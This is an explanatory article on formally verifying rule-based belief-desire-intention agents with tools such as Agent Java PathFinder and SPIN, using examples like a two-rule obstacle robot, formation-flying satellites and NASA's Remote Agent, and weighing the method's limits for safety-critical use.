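# Formal verification of rule-based autonomous agents and its readiness for safety-critical use

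## Rule-based agents and what it means to verify them

Formal verification of autonomous agents, which are programs that decide for themselves what to do next, uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automatic search to show that their decisions will always meet a precisely stated requirement. The method suits agents that decide by explicit rules, because a person or a program can read the rules and work through every case they cover. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a rescue robot, a satellite and a pilotless aircraft among the scenarios to which researchers had already applied it. Engineers often rate how close such work is to routine use by its technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation).

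### A robot with two rules

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, the Manchester computer scientist Louise Dennis introduces the approach with a robot that has only two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops; if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. Software between the sensors and the rules reduces the raw data to two statements, `obstacle` and `path`, each either present or absent. The rules pick a command, and a separate control system carries it out.

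One would want this robot to try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Whether it does so depends on which rule takes priority when both apply:

| What the robot believes | Command if the obstacle rule comes first | Command if the path rule comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none |
| Obstacle only | stop | stop |
| Path only | follow path | follow path |
| Obstacle and path | stop | follow path |

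The mistake appears only in the last row. Dennis reports that such mistakes, where several things happen at once and the programmer has not properly decided which takes priority, are typical of the errors her group's checks find.

Here is the robot as a program in Gwendolen, a language whose designers built it with verification in mind (lightly simplified, and with a standing goal added so that the rules have something to serve):

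```
Initial beliefs:                    // none; the sensors will supply them
Initial goals:  patrol [achieve]    // nothing ever adds the belief "patrol",
                                    // so the agent never drops this goal
Plans:
+!patrol [achieve] : { B obstacle } <- stop;         // rule 1, first choice
+!patrol [achieve] : { B path }     <- follow_path;  // rule 2, second choice
```

Each plan begins with the event that triggers it. Here `+!patrol` means that the agent has acquired the goal `patrol`. The guard, in braces, is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and the body, after the arrow, lists what the agent does. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) uses the same notation for a search robot and explains that an agent with an achievement goal must keep attempting that goal's plans until it acquires the matching belief.

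A programmer might tighten the second guard to `{ B path, ~B obstacle }`, where `~` means "the agent does not believe", so that the order of the plans no longer matters. But the agent lacks the belief `obstacle` both when the way is clear and when the sensor has failed, so this guard can't distinguish the two cases. The 2013 search robot's rule is safer in this respect. The robot concludes that an area is empty only if it believes every square in it is empty, so it needs positive evidence for each square.

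### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Programs like this one follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Its ideas come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning in humans. Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System implemented these ideas in software in 1987, and *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) traces a wide range of later programming languages to that system.

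"Belief" is a technical word here. It means a stored statement that the program treats as true, about the world, itself or other agents, and it may be incomplete or simply wrong. A desire, which programmers usually call a goal, is a state of affairs the agent is there to bring about. Plans are recipes that the programmer supplies in advance. Each fits some situations and not others: walking to a place is a sensible way to get there if it is near, to take an example from *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012). Once the agent has picked a plan and started on it, the plan becomes an intention. (Usage varies a little. Dennis applies the word to the goals an agent is actively pursuing, the 2012 paper to the partly executed plans themselves.)

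The agent runs through a fixed reasoning cycle. Suppose the two-rule robot is rolling along its path and a chair comes into range.

1. It perceives: the sensor software reports `obstacle` alongside `path`.
2. It updates its beliefs, adding `obstacle`. An agent that works with others also reads its messages at about this point.
3. It selects a plan. Both guards now hold, and the agent takes the plan listed first.
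4. It executes a step, sending `stop` to the control system, and the cycle starts again.

Real plans have longer bodies than these, and an agent usually carries them out one step at a time, so new perceptions can arrive partway through. *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020), whose delivery robot runs on the BDI language Jason, describes an agent that reassesses its intentions as the cycle repeats and drops those that no longer apply. Commitment to plans makes the program harder to check, because two agents with identical beliefs can act differently if they are in the middle of different plans. A table of beliefs and commands like the one above is therefore enough only for very simple agents.

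### A small decision-maker above a larger robot

The agent is a small part of the machine. In the architecture Dennis describes, it sits above and coordinates image classifiers, motion planners, software that locates the robot while mapping its surroundings, schedulers, and monitors that check for failing components. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the agent chooses a destination and the autopilot can then fly there without help. The agent needs to decide again only when the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

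This division of labour makes the agent checkable. A moving robot has positions, speeds and sensor readings that vary continuously, so nobody can enumerate them. Dennis argues that the agent rarely if ever bases a choice on an exact sensor value. It may need an alert that a value has crossed a threshold, which other components supply, typically as a yes or no. A range-finder that measures up to ten metres in millimetres has 10,000 possible readings, but the belief "something is closer than one metre" is either true or false. An agent with n such beliefs has 2ⁿ possible combinations of them, which is four for the two-rule robot and 1,024 for an agent with ten beliefs. A computer can check that many, although the number doubles with each added belief.

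Thresholds can provide more than one alarm. The robot in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) has separate plans for the beliefs `danger_red` and `danger_orange`, so its agent can reason about two levels of danger without using a measured quantity.

The drawback is that proofs about the agent don't cover the threshold itself. If an engineer sets it at one metre and the robot needs 1.3 metres to stop, the robot will hit the chair even if the agent's rules are flawless.

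### Verification, testing and temporal logic

Dennis defines formal verification as assessing whether a formal specification holds of a formal description of a system. Verification therefore requires a description precise enough to reason about and a requirement written in a logical language.

A model checker automatically checks a requirement against a model that defines all possible executions of the system. If a run violates the requirement, the tool returns it as a counterexample, which shows the programmer where to look. Program model checking works on the executable program itself, so there is no separate model to get wrong. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for Gwendolen programs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that the code AJPF checks is the code the agent will run in operation, and that checking it beforehand does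 not slow the agent down. Dennis needs four runs to check the two-rule robot. She says the method is limited by our ability to characterise all the executions and feasibly explore them.

In theorem proving, a person derives the requirement from axioms describing the system, usually with software that checks each step. One proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as every speed below some maximum, which makes the technique useful for continuous control. It generally requires more human skill and time than model checking.

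Testing, by contrast, runs the system on chosen inputs and observes the result. Luckcuck and colleagues hold that testing and simulation, though common, are insufficient on their own to ensure that an autonomous robot is correct or to supply the evidence for certifying it. They argue this because such robots depend heavily on decision-making software and are increasingly used where failure is dangerous, but they do not measure how many faults testing misses. The two-rule robot shows how testing can miss a fault. A tester who puts a box on a bare floor sees the robot stop, and one who lays down an empty path sees the robot follow it. Both rules pass these tests, but the fault appears only when the box is on the path. With dozens of beliefs, testers will not think of every such combination.

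Testing still covers things that proof does not, because it involves the physical robot and its surroundings. In a study at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, a robot called BERT 2 handed table legs to a person, and was meant to let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip were right. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team combined formal verification, simulation-based tests and physical experiments, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements of the others. Using proof and testing together in this way seems more sensible than treating them as rivals.

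To state requirements about behaviour over time, verifiers use temporal logic. Its two basic operators are □, "always", and ♢, "eventually": □p means that p holds at every point of a run, ♢p that p holds at some point from now on. AJPF adds operators for the contents of the agent's mind, so to speak: B for what it believes, G for its goals, A for the actions it takes and I for its intentions. The requirement on the two-rule robot becomes

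□(B obstacle → ♢ A stop)

or, in words, at every point in every run, if the agent believes there is an obstacle then at that point or later it issues the command to stop.

The formula is weaker than it looks. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that stopped an hour later would satisfy it. "A stop" records only that the agent gave the command, not that the robot came to rest. The formula may also be the wrong requirement. Suppose the goal were `arrived` instead of `patrol`, so that the robot could actually achieve it. The agent would drop the goal on arrival, and an obstacle appearing afterwards would trigger neither plan. The formula would then be false of the program, although a parked robot has no need to stop. The tool would return that run as a counterexample, and a person would have to decide whether the program or the requirement was at fault.

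Safety and liveness properties recur throughout the field. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to refute it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so refuting it takes an infinite run in which it never does. The formula above has elements of both, with "always" on the outside and a requirement that something good happens on the inside. Engineers want both kinds of property because a robot that never moves is safe around chairs but does nothing useful.

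### What the agent chooses and what then happens

"The agent never chooses to follow the path while it believes there is an obstacle on it" and "the robot never hits anything" are different claims. Much confusion about verified agents comes from treating the first as a more careful wording of the second.

The first statement refers only to beliefs and commands. These are internal to the program and have finitely many combinations, so a model checker can check them all. The second refers to a collision, which is an event in the world that none of the operators B, G, A and I refers to. Deriving the second statement from the first requires at least two more facts: that the sensors and their software report every obstacle soon enough, and that the brakes stop the robot in the distance left.

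Some school physics makes the gap concrete. Let the robot travel at speed v, let t be the total delay between an obstacle crossing the threshold distance d and the brakes biting, and let the brakes slow the robot at a constant rate a. It stops short of a stationary obstacle only if

d > vt + v²/2a

At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the right-hand side is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres, so a threshold of one metre leaves 20 centimetres to spare. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the right-hand side rises to 1.3 metres and the robot hits the chair, even though the agent believes there is an obstacle and issues the command to stop, as the proof guarantees. Further checking of the agent would not find the problem, because d, v, t and a do not appear in its program. Other methods can prove facts about sensors and brakes, under assumptions,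 and engineers can combine those proofs with the one about the agent.

There are two reasons to verify the narrower statement. First, nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will lead to, whereas the agent's program is available in full. Second, it matches how we judge people. We call a driver competent if she considered the information she had and made the safest choice she could see, and we distinguish a driver who did not see the cyclist from one who did and drove on. Checking choices lets us make the same distinction for machines. If the property holds and an accident happens anyway, investigators can rule out a programmed decision to go ahead despite a known danger, and can look for a false belief or a failed actuator. Farrell and colleagues include a similar idea in their definition of active safety, under which a system performs only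 actions that "do not intentionally lead to an unsafe state".

The comparison with people is limited, because driving tests include an eyesight check and the verification of the agent includes nothing equivalent. An agent that never believes there is an obstacle, because its camera's lens cap is on, satisfies □(B obstacle → ♢ A stop) in every run. A property of the agent's choices is only as useful as the beliefs it depends on. Verifying it gives a real guarantee about one component, but does not guarantee that the robot is safe.

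Properties that sound like achievements need the same care. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the example of an agent that will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". This property concerns only what the agent will believe, so a faulty positioning system could make it true when the agent is a hundred metres from the goal.

### Which other systems count

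This research mainly concerns BDI programs, but the same reasoning applies to any agent whose decisions follow explicit rules. The Care-O-bot, a robot assistant at the University of Hertfordshire, operates in a house with sensors that monitor the rooms and the people in them. Sets of high-level production rules, of the form "if this holds, do that", govern its movement, speech and lights. Farrell and colleagues describe how researchers applied model checking to its decision-making. Because users can create new behaviours, the robot's rules may change after they have been verified, so the researchers also provided support for verifying a new behaviour when a user enters it.

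Rules can come from experts who have never programmed a robot. The University of York's *DAISY* is a proof-of-concept system for triage, the first sorting of patients in a hospital emergency department. It guides the patient through measuring vital signs such as blood pressure and temperature, and records their age, sex, symptoms and the parts of the body affected. An algorithm called dAvInci then applies rules specified by clinicians and produces a form listing possible diagnoses, suggested investigations, simple treatments such as painkillers, and referrals. The clinician confirms, adds or strikes out items and makes the final judgement, so DAISY has less autonomy than the Care-O-bot. Its developers based the recommendations on readable rules so that doctors could compare the system's reasoning with their own.

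That makes DAISY's rules open to formal verification, but the verification methods Farrell and colleagues list for it are an examinable decision process and review by stakeholders, not model checking or proof. Their June 2026 report, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, also states that nobody has yet evaluated the system with real patients. However, ISRCTN's entry for *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024) gives a final enrolment of 156 patients at Scarborough Hospital, the last of them in March 2026, with no results as of April. The trial mainly assessed whether patients find DAISY acceptable, and secondarily whether its reports agree with clinicians' opinions. York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals' *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025) states that participants' treatment would depend only on the clinician's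 diagnosis.

DAISY's rules can also conflict. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces a sample of the rules researchers have drafted for its conduct, which are separate from its clinical rules. One requires DAISY, on meeting a user, to examine the patient within 30 minutes unless the patient is stressed. Another forbids it to examine patients of a certain religion, except at a user's direction or in a medical emergency. If a calm patient of that religion has given no directions and is not an emergency, the first rule, read literally, requires an examination and the second prohibits it. As with the obstacle on the path, a mechanical consistency check would catch the conflict because the rules are written down. It would not show whether the clinical rules are good medicine. That requires records of correct triage decisions to compare against,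 and the University of York team found that the available data lacked the triage assessments they needed.

The method does not apply to a purely learned controller, such as a neural network trained to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a controller may avoid obstacles, perhaps better than the two-rule robot does, but it contains no statement `obstacle` that is either present or absent, no plan with a guard, and no identifiable goal. The property "if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop" is therefore undefined for it. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between symbolic and learned systems as a compromise, because symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better. Some properties of trained networks can still be proved. Researchers in an active field with its own annual competition build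 tools that can prove, for example, that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a given range. These proofs cover only inputs and outputs, and Farrell and colleagues consider fitting them into guarantees about a whole system still an open problem.

Many robots combine a neural network with a rule-based agent. The network reports `obstacle` when it detects one in the camera image, and the agent decides what to do about it. The agent itself is no harder to verify than it would be without the network, but the network's mistakes give it false beliefs.

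## Checking every run of the agent program itself

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a program model checker in the Model Checking Agent Programming Languages (MCAPL) framework. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presented MCAPL as the first comprehensive system of its kind.

### From agent program to search

An interpreter written in Java runs a Gwendolen program by reading its plans and beliefs and working through the reasoning cycle. MCAPL includes the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a toolkit for building such interpreters that provides ready-made Java structures for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions. With it, Dennis and colleagues took about a week to write an interpreter for the small agent language SAAPL and two weeks for another, GOAL.

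The interpreter runs inside Java PathFinder (JPF), an open-source checker for Java programs. JPF is a virtual machine, a program that executes compiled Java, but unlike an ordinary one it can save the complete state of the running program and return to it later. After each run, JPF backs up to the last point where the program could have continued differently, tries an alternative from there, and repeats this until no alternatives remain.

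Most of those choice points lie outside a Gwendolen agent. By default, the interpreter takes the first applicable plan in the list, so an agent with given beliefs and intentions has only one possible next step. A small Java program simulates the robot's surroundings and supplies a random selection of perceptions whenever the agent requests them. A normal run uses one random value, but JPF splits the search there and follows each possible value in turn. A system of several agents adds the choice of which agent moves next. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), a study of agents that reason about the organisation they belong to, describes a scheduler that keeps a list of active agents so that the search can branch to each of them.

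AJPF then searches for a run that violates the requirement. It negates the requirement and translates the negation into a Büchi automaton, a machine with a finite set of states that reads a run one step at a time. Some of these states are marked "accepting". If the automaton can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading a run, that run satisfies the negation and therefore violates the original requirement.

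After each full reasoning cycle, AJPF works out which beliefs, goals and actions in the requirement currently hold and advances the automaton accordingly. The search therefore explores pairs made up of a program state and an automaton state. AJPF builds each pair as the search reaches it, so it can report a violation before building the rest.

The search can finish even when a run is infinite, such as that of a robot on endless patrol, because JPF compares each state it reaches with those it has already stored. If the program has finitely many distinct states, every infinite run must repeat one, and the same continuations are possible each time. An infinite run that breaks the requirement therefore appears among the pairs as a loop through an accepting state. If AJPF finds such a loop, it stops and reports the steps that led there as a counterexample. If it checks all the pairs without finding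 one, no run of the program breaks the requirement, given the perceptions that the stand-in environment can supply.

A small change to a program can stop state matching from working. If the programmer adds a counter that records how many cycles the robot has completed, no two states are identical, and a search that would have finished after a dozen states never ends. JPF lets programmers mark such variables so that the comparison ignores them. The toolkit's developers also grouped long stretches of interpreter code into atomic sections, where JPF does not look for alternatives.

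In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues measured the effect of this tailoring by checking an agent that has to pick up an object. Plain JPF took 7 minutes and 3 seconds and visited 11,080 states, while AJPF took 4 seconds and visited 11. One drawback of the speed-up is that AJPF evaluates requirements only at the end of a reasoning cycle, so it misses a belief that the agent adds and removes within one cycle. Bordini and colleagues warn users to avoid requirements that are sensitive to such changes.

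### Writing requirements for AJPF

Besides the operators B, G, I and A, the property language has a fifth, P, for perceptions. All five have exact meanings in terms of the interpreter's data:

- B f: the statement f follows from the agent's beliefs, by whatever rules of inference its programming language uses.
- G f: f is among the agent's goals.
- I f: f is among its goals and the agent has selected a plan for it.
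- A f: the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it.
- P f: f is a perception that currently holds in the environment.

These can be combined using "and", "or", "not", □, ♢ and U ("until"). The 'until' formula p U q requires q to become true at some point and p to hold at every point before that. Operators such as "believes" do not nest, so one can't ask whether the searching robot believes that the lifting robot believes the person is free.

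Translating English into this language takes more care than the short formulas suggest. A simple case is the requirement that a car accelerates only when it believes this is safe:

□(A accelerate → B safe)

The arrow runs from the action to the belief. Reversing it would oblige the car to accelerate whenever it was safe to do so.

A second example comes from a pair of rescue robots in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, one of which searches for a trapped person while the other lifts rubble. One would like to show that once the lifter believes there is a person at some location, it eventually believes the person is free. That requirement fails, because the lifter keeps working until its sensors report that the rubble is clear, and nothing in its program guarantees that they ever will. The researchers could prove only that the robot eventually intends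 to free the person or already believes the person is free:

□(B human → ♢(I free ∨ B free))

The program alone can guarantee no more than this. Anything stronger needs an assumption about rubble.

Dennis gives a requirement for cars that join a platoon, a convoy in which each vehicle automatically follows the one in front. If a vehicle has a goal to join but never believes it has received the leader's confirmation, it never initiates joining. Leaving the goal aside, since a car without one should not join either, a literal translation is

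□¬B confirmed → □¬A join

This formula permits something nobody wants. Suppose a car pushes in first and receives the confirmation ten seconds later. In that run it is false that the car *never* believed it had confirmation, so the formula makes no demand and the run passes. A better requirement is that the car does not join until it believes the leader has confirmed:

(¬A join U B confirmed) ∨ □¬A join

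The part after the "or" covers runs in which confirmation never arrives, and in those the car must never join.

The language also has no way to express "for every". The rescue team had to write out nine separate terms to require that the searching robot visit every square of a three-by-three grid. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, checked a simulated taxi that, when it cannot avoid a crash, should hit a low-damage obstacle if there is one in any direction and a moderate-damage one otherwise. A formula for this rule also has to go through the directions and damage levels case by case. Fernandes and colleagues say they aimed to verify the agent's plans, not to evaluate a real vehicle, and their taxi drives on a simple grid whose obstacles never move.

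### The two-rule robot, checked

The two-rule robot is small enough to follow the whole search by hand. The requirement was □(B obstacle → ♢ A stop). Its negation is ♢(B obstacle ∧ □¬A stop), which means that at some point the agent believes there is an obstacle, and from then on `stop` is never its latest command.

The automaton needs only two states: *watching*, where it starts, and *alarm*, which is accepting. It can remain in *watching* forever, or move to *alarm* after any cycle that ends with the agent believing there is an obstacle and its latest command not being `stop`. It can stay in *alarm* only while the latest command is still not `stop`. Moving to *alarm* amounts to assuming that the robot will never stop from then on, and the search abandons that assumption if the robot does stop.

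Suppose for now that the sensors report the same thing throughout a run, which gives the four runs Dennis counts.

| Perceived in every cycle | Can the automaton reach *alarm* if the obstacle rule comes first? | And if the path rule comes first? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No, the agent never believes there is an obstacle | No, for the same reason |
| Path only | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
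| Obstacle only | No, the latest command is `stop` | No, the latest command is `stop` |
| Obstacle and path | No, the latest command is `stop` | Yes, the latest command is `follow_path` |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the agent perceives both things in its first cycle, takes the first plan whose guard holds, and sends `follow_path`. The automaton moves to *alarm*. In the second cycle, the beliefs, the command and the automaton's state are unchanged. JPF has already stored this pair of program and automaton states, so the search has found a loop through an accepting state, and AJPF reports a violation with the steps that led to it. The programmer sees that the agent believes there is an obstacle, follows the path and then does the same again, and corrects the fault by swapping two lines.

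Real sensor readings can change from cycle to cycle. Allowing for this gives infinitely many runs but still few states. Two beliefs give four combinations, and the latest command has three possible values (`stop`, `follow_path` or none yet), so the program has at most 12 states and the search has at most 24 pairs to check. If the obstacle rule comes first, the latest command is `stop` in every state where the agent believes there is an obstacle, so the automaton never reaches *alarm*.

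The faulty program also has harmless runs. If the path sensor drops out for a single cycle, the agent sees only the obstacle and stops, which satisfies "eventually" however late it happens. The counterexample requires both perceptions to persist forever, so a programmer might dismiss it as unrealistic. Deleting the ♢ gives the stricter requirement □(B obstacle → A stop). The faulty program violates this if it has both perceptions for even one cycle, while the correct program still satisfies it because this robot perceives and acts within the same cycle.

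### Satellites that had already passed their tests

The most informative trial of AJPF in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making* used Gwendolen agents that programmers had written, without verification in mind, to control satellites flying in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, with two fuel lines per thruster. The agent had to reach its place in the formation and switch fuel lines if one ruptured.

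The team tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures at chosen points, and in a laboratory, where people pushed physical model satellites off course to see whether they recovered. The team began checking the software with AJPF only after it had a working system.

The check led the programmers to add several plans for situations they had missed. In one, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when a report came in that a thruster had broken. In another, the agent had repaired a thruster, and then a report came in that it was broken again. In both, information changed quickly at an awkward moment. The researchers present this as evidence that verification can find errors that simulation and testing missed. This is fair evidence, but they do not report how many test runs they had made, so readers cannot tell how much more testing would have found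 the same gaps.

The timings come from a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. The "inputs" column counts the perceptions or messages that might arrive each time the agent acted.

| Requirement | Inputs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and execution of plans succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds, it eventually believes that it is holding position or that a thruster is broken | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
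| If one thruster may fail but switching fuel lines always repairs it, it eventually believes it is holding position | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If all followers respond, the leader eventually believes they have formed a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader never believes it has put two satellites in the left-hand position | 4 | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| A follower reports that it is in position only if it believes so | 4 | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
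| If all followers respond, a leader that believes they are in a square eventually believes they are in a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Almost every row begins with "if" because the agent can't ensure that a planner returns a plan or that a colleague answers, so these have to be stated as assumptions. The researchers regard this as an advantage because readers can see the assumptions in the theorem instead of searching for them in the code of a simulated world. But each assumption makes the formula longer and its automaton larger, so verification takes longer. The third row covers the failure of only one thruster because adding the same conditions for the other two made the automaton too large to construct in reasonable time.

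The team also checked that the leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions at once, but the printed formula doesn't fully express this. It requires only that if the leader believes satellite 1 is on the left, it does not believe that satellite 1 is both in the middle and on the right, so a satellite assigned to the left and the middle would pass. The formula should have "or" instead of "and", as the neighbouring formula about two satellites in one position does. This may be only a misprint, but AJPF would check the wrong formula just as exhaustively and report success in the same way. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formulas back into natural language so that people without training in logic can compare them with the requirements. This seems sensible even for people who have that training.

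*Practical Verification* gives no state counts or times for its other two case studies. For the rescue robots, AJPF showed that the searcher believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. For an adaptive cruise control that followed the lane rules of the UK Highway Code, AJPF showed that the car changes lane only in a direction it believes to be safe. Another team had already proved the underlying distance rule safe for simpler controllers, so this check was meant to confirm that the extra overtaking rules had not broken it.

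### Why more testing does not close the gap

The satellite faults depended on a particular order of events. The number of possible orders grows very quickly in a BDI program, mainly because when a plan fails, the agent tries another plan for the same goal.

An agent might have two plans for a goal, A and B, each consisting of one action that either succeeds or fails. Circumstances determine which it tries first. If actions never fail, there are two possible runs. If they can fail, there are six. The agent achieves the goal in four of them (A works, B works, A fails and then B works, B fails and then A works) and fails in the other two.

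Now suppose each plan for a larger goal consists of two such smaller goals in sequence. If each smaller goal can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, the plan can succeed in P = s² ways and fail in Q = f + sf ways, since either the first goal fails or the first succeeds and the second fails. A goal with two such plans can succeed in 2P + 2QP ways and fail in 2Q² ways. For s = 4 and f = 2, this gives 352 ways to succeed and 200 to fail. One more level gives about 17.5 billion ways to succeed and 10 billion to fail. The program then has only 42 plans, and it would have 128 runs if nothing could fail.

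Michael Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield generalized this calculation in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014), and they too found that failure handling had a much larger effect on the number of runs than they had expected. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017), Winikoff considered an easier requirement, that tests exercise every branch at least once rather than cover every path through the program, which takes far fewer tests. In the example above, 64 well-chosen runs would be enough to show each of the 32 actions both succeeding and failing.

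The easier target is reasonable for many purposes, but it would not reliably have caught the satellite faults, which were missing plans. A test suite can exercise every branch of a program without ever producing the situation the programmer forgot to write a branch for.

A model checker could not follow twenty-seven billion runs one at a time either, but AJPF does not have to, because many runs pass through the same states. In the example, the agent's state depends on which plan it is trying at each of the three levels, whether the alternative has already failed, and which of the two smaller goals it has reached in the upper two levels. That makes 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 states. Two runs that reach the same state by different routes have identical possible futures, so AJPF explores those futures only once. This helps less if the agent remembers its history. An agent that stores a belief about every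 failure has many more distinct states, so a programmer who wants a checkable agent should be careful about what it remembers.

### What limits the method

Even with state matching, the number of states grows quickly with each added perception. In the satellite table, going from two possible inputs to eight raised the number of combinations from 4 to 256 and the number of states from 33 to 16,609, although the requirement also changed, so the inputs are not the only cause. Adding agents has a similar effect. When Dennis and colleagues ran auctions and a task-sharing protocol with a handful of agents, the state space grew exponentially as they added more. The form of the requirement has a smaller effect. On one version of the task-sharing protocol, the number of states ranged from 79 to 294 depending on the formula.

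These state counts are tiny by the standards of model checking, where tools routinely handle millions of states. AJPF's difficulty is the time it spends on each state. The agent's interpreter has to execute a full reasoning cycle to get from one state to the next. The interpreter runs on JPF's virtual machine, which is a Java program running on an ordinary virtual machine. In the pick-up example, 11 states required about a million Java instructions. In the satellite study, each state took between about 0.15 and 1.2 seconds, and the slow cases involved a lot of logical inference inside the agent.

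Dennis and colleagues compared their tool with earlier ones on a pair of simulated robots that collect and burn rubbish on Mars:

| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Spin, a long-established model checker | 333,413 | 65 s |
| Earlier translation into JPF | 236,946 | 18 h |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 h |

AJPF explored about a fourteenth as many states as Spin and took about 500 times as long, which makes it roughly 7,000 times slower per state. The comparison between the two JPF rows is less reliable, because JPF had changed in the meantime. Dennis and colleagues concede that Spin was vastly more efficient, but AJPF is more general. The Spin figure came from a hand-built encoding of a single agent language, and every other language would need its own. This trade-off explains why some of the same researchers later exported AJPF's models to faster checkers.

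All these timings are more than ten years old. Faster computers alone should have shortened them, but it is hard to tell by how much because no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the measurements. A later cruise-control check that Dennis reports still took 32 minutes for fewer than 5,000 states. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* used AJPF in 2022 to check a robot's agent against its stated guarantees to the other components, so the tool has remained in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy* appeared online in June 2026, but its first page is dated October 2022 and it describes the same combination of Gwendolen and AJPF, so it is not evidence of recent progress.

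AJPF also can't check some properties, however long it runs. Its property language can state that something eventually happens, but not how soon. Dennis found that it couldn't express requirements on how long a car may take to join a platoon, so her team used a different checker for those. The language can't express probabilities either. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Michael Fisher, one of AJPF's developers, said people would want to verify, for example, that a realistic robot has at least an 80% probability of replying within 30 seconds when someone asks it something. He added that one might also want to include the robot's beliefs and intentions in such a requirement, and that logicians had not yet studied such combinations in much detail.

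A successful check also depends on the interpreter. Dennis and colleagues did not prove that their interpreters follow the languages' published definitions, and for GOAL they implemented a variant. A GOAL program that passes in AJPF could therefore behave differently on another GOAL platform. If the robot runs the same interpreter as the checker, the risk is smaller for Gwendolen, which grew out of the toolkit's development.

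Muehlhauser asked Fisher whether a system with 100,000 rules would still be more transparent than a statistical model with 100,000 nodes. Fisher thought the rules would stay relatively transparent, but that the methods of proof would not scale as well and that verifying very large agents would probably be infeasible. This is an expert's judgement, but the timings above give good reason to believe it, since adding one belief can double the checker's work, while the time a person needs to read the rules grows roughly in proportion to their number.

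He proposed keeping the agent small. He hoped a good symbolic language could reduce those 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100, and he preferred to leave planning to separate modules below the agent. The agent would call a planner, receive a few options and choose among them. The satellite agent already worked this way. Its code never examined the plans it received for reaching a position, so the team could replace them all with a single placeholder during the check.

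## Translating the agent into another checker or a proof assistant

An engineer can get around AJPF's slowness and the limits of its property language by describing the agent in the input language of a faster or more expressive tool, as Dennis's platooning team did with the timed checker UPPAAL. A proof about the resulting model applies to the original program only if the two behave alike.

### The Remote Agent

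In May 1999 a NASA program called the Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1. It had a planner, a fault-diagnosis component, and an executive that carried out the plans. The executive was a Lisp program that ran many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had modelled part of the executive two years earlier in Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN.

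The model covered the way tasks reserve what they need. One task may want a camera on while another wants it off, so a task must first lock the property it wants in a table. A background process, the daemon, compares this table with a database of what is currently true on board. If a locked property has failed, the daemon interrupts the tasks that depend on it. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela by leaving out most of what did not affect the lock table, and they allowed only a limited number of tasks and properties so that the search would finish. They then checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that tasks always learn of a broken property:

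□(property_broken → ♢ tasks_informed)

The search typically took 20 seconds or less and covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model. It led the group to five errors. One violated the rule about releasing locks, three violated the formula above, and the fifth merely made some code run twice. The paper's abstract describes all five as concurrency errors, but its detailed account puts only the first four in that class. The executive's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

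One of them was in the daemon, which worked roughly like this:

```
repeat forever:
    compare the lock table with the database and repair any mismatch
    if no event has arrived since the last comparison:
                                   // an event arriving here goes unnoticed
        sleep until the next event
```

If a property breaks after the daemon decides to sleep but before it is asleep, the signal comes too early to wake it. The group suggested making the test and the sleep a single uninterruptible step.

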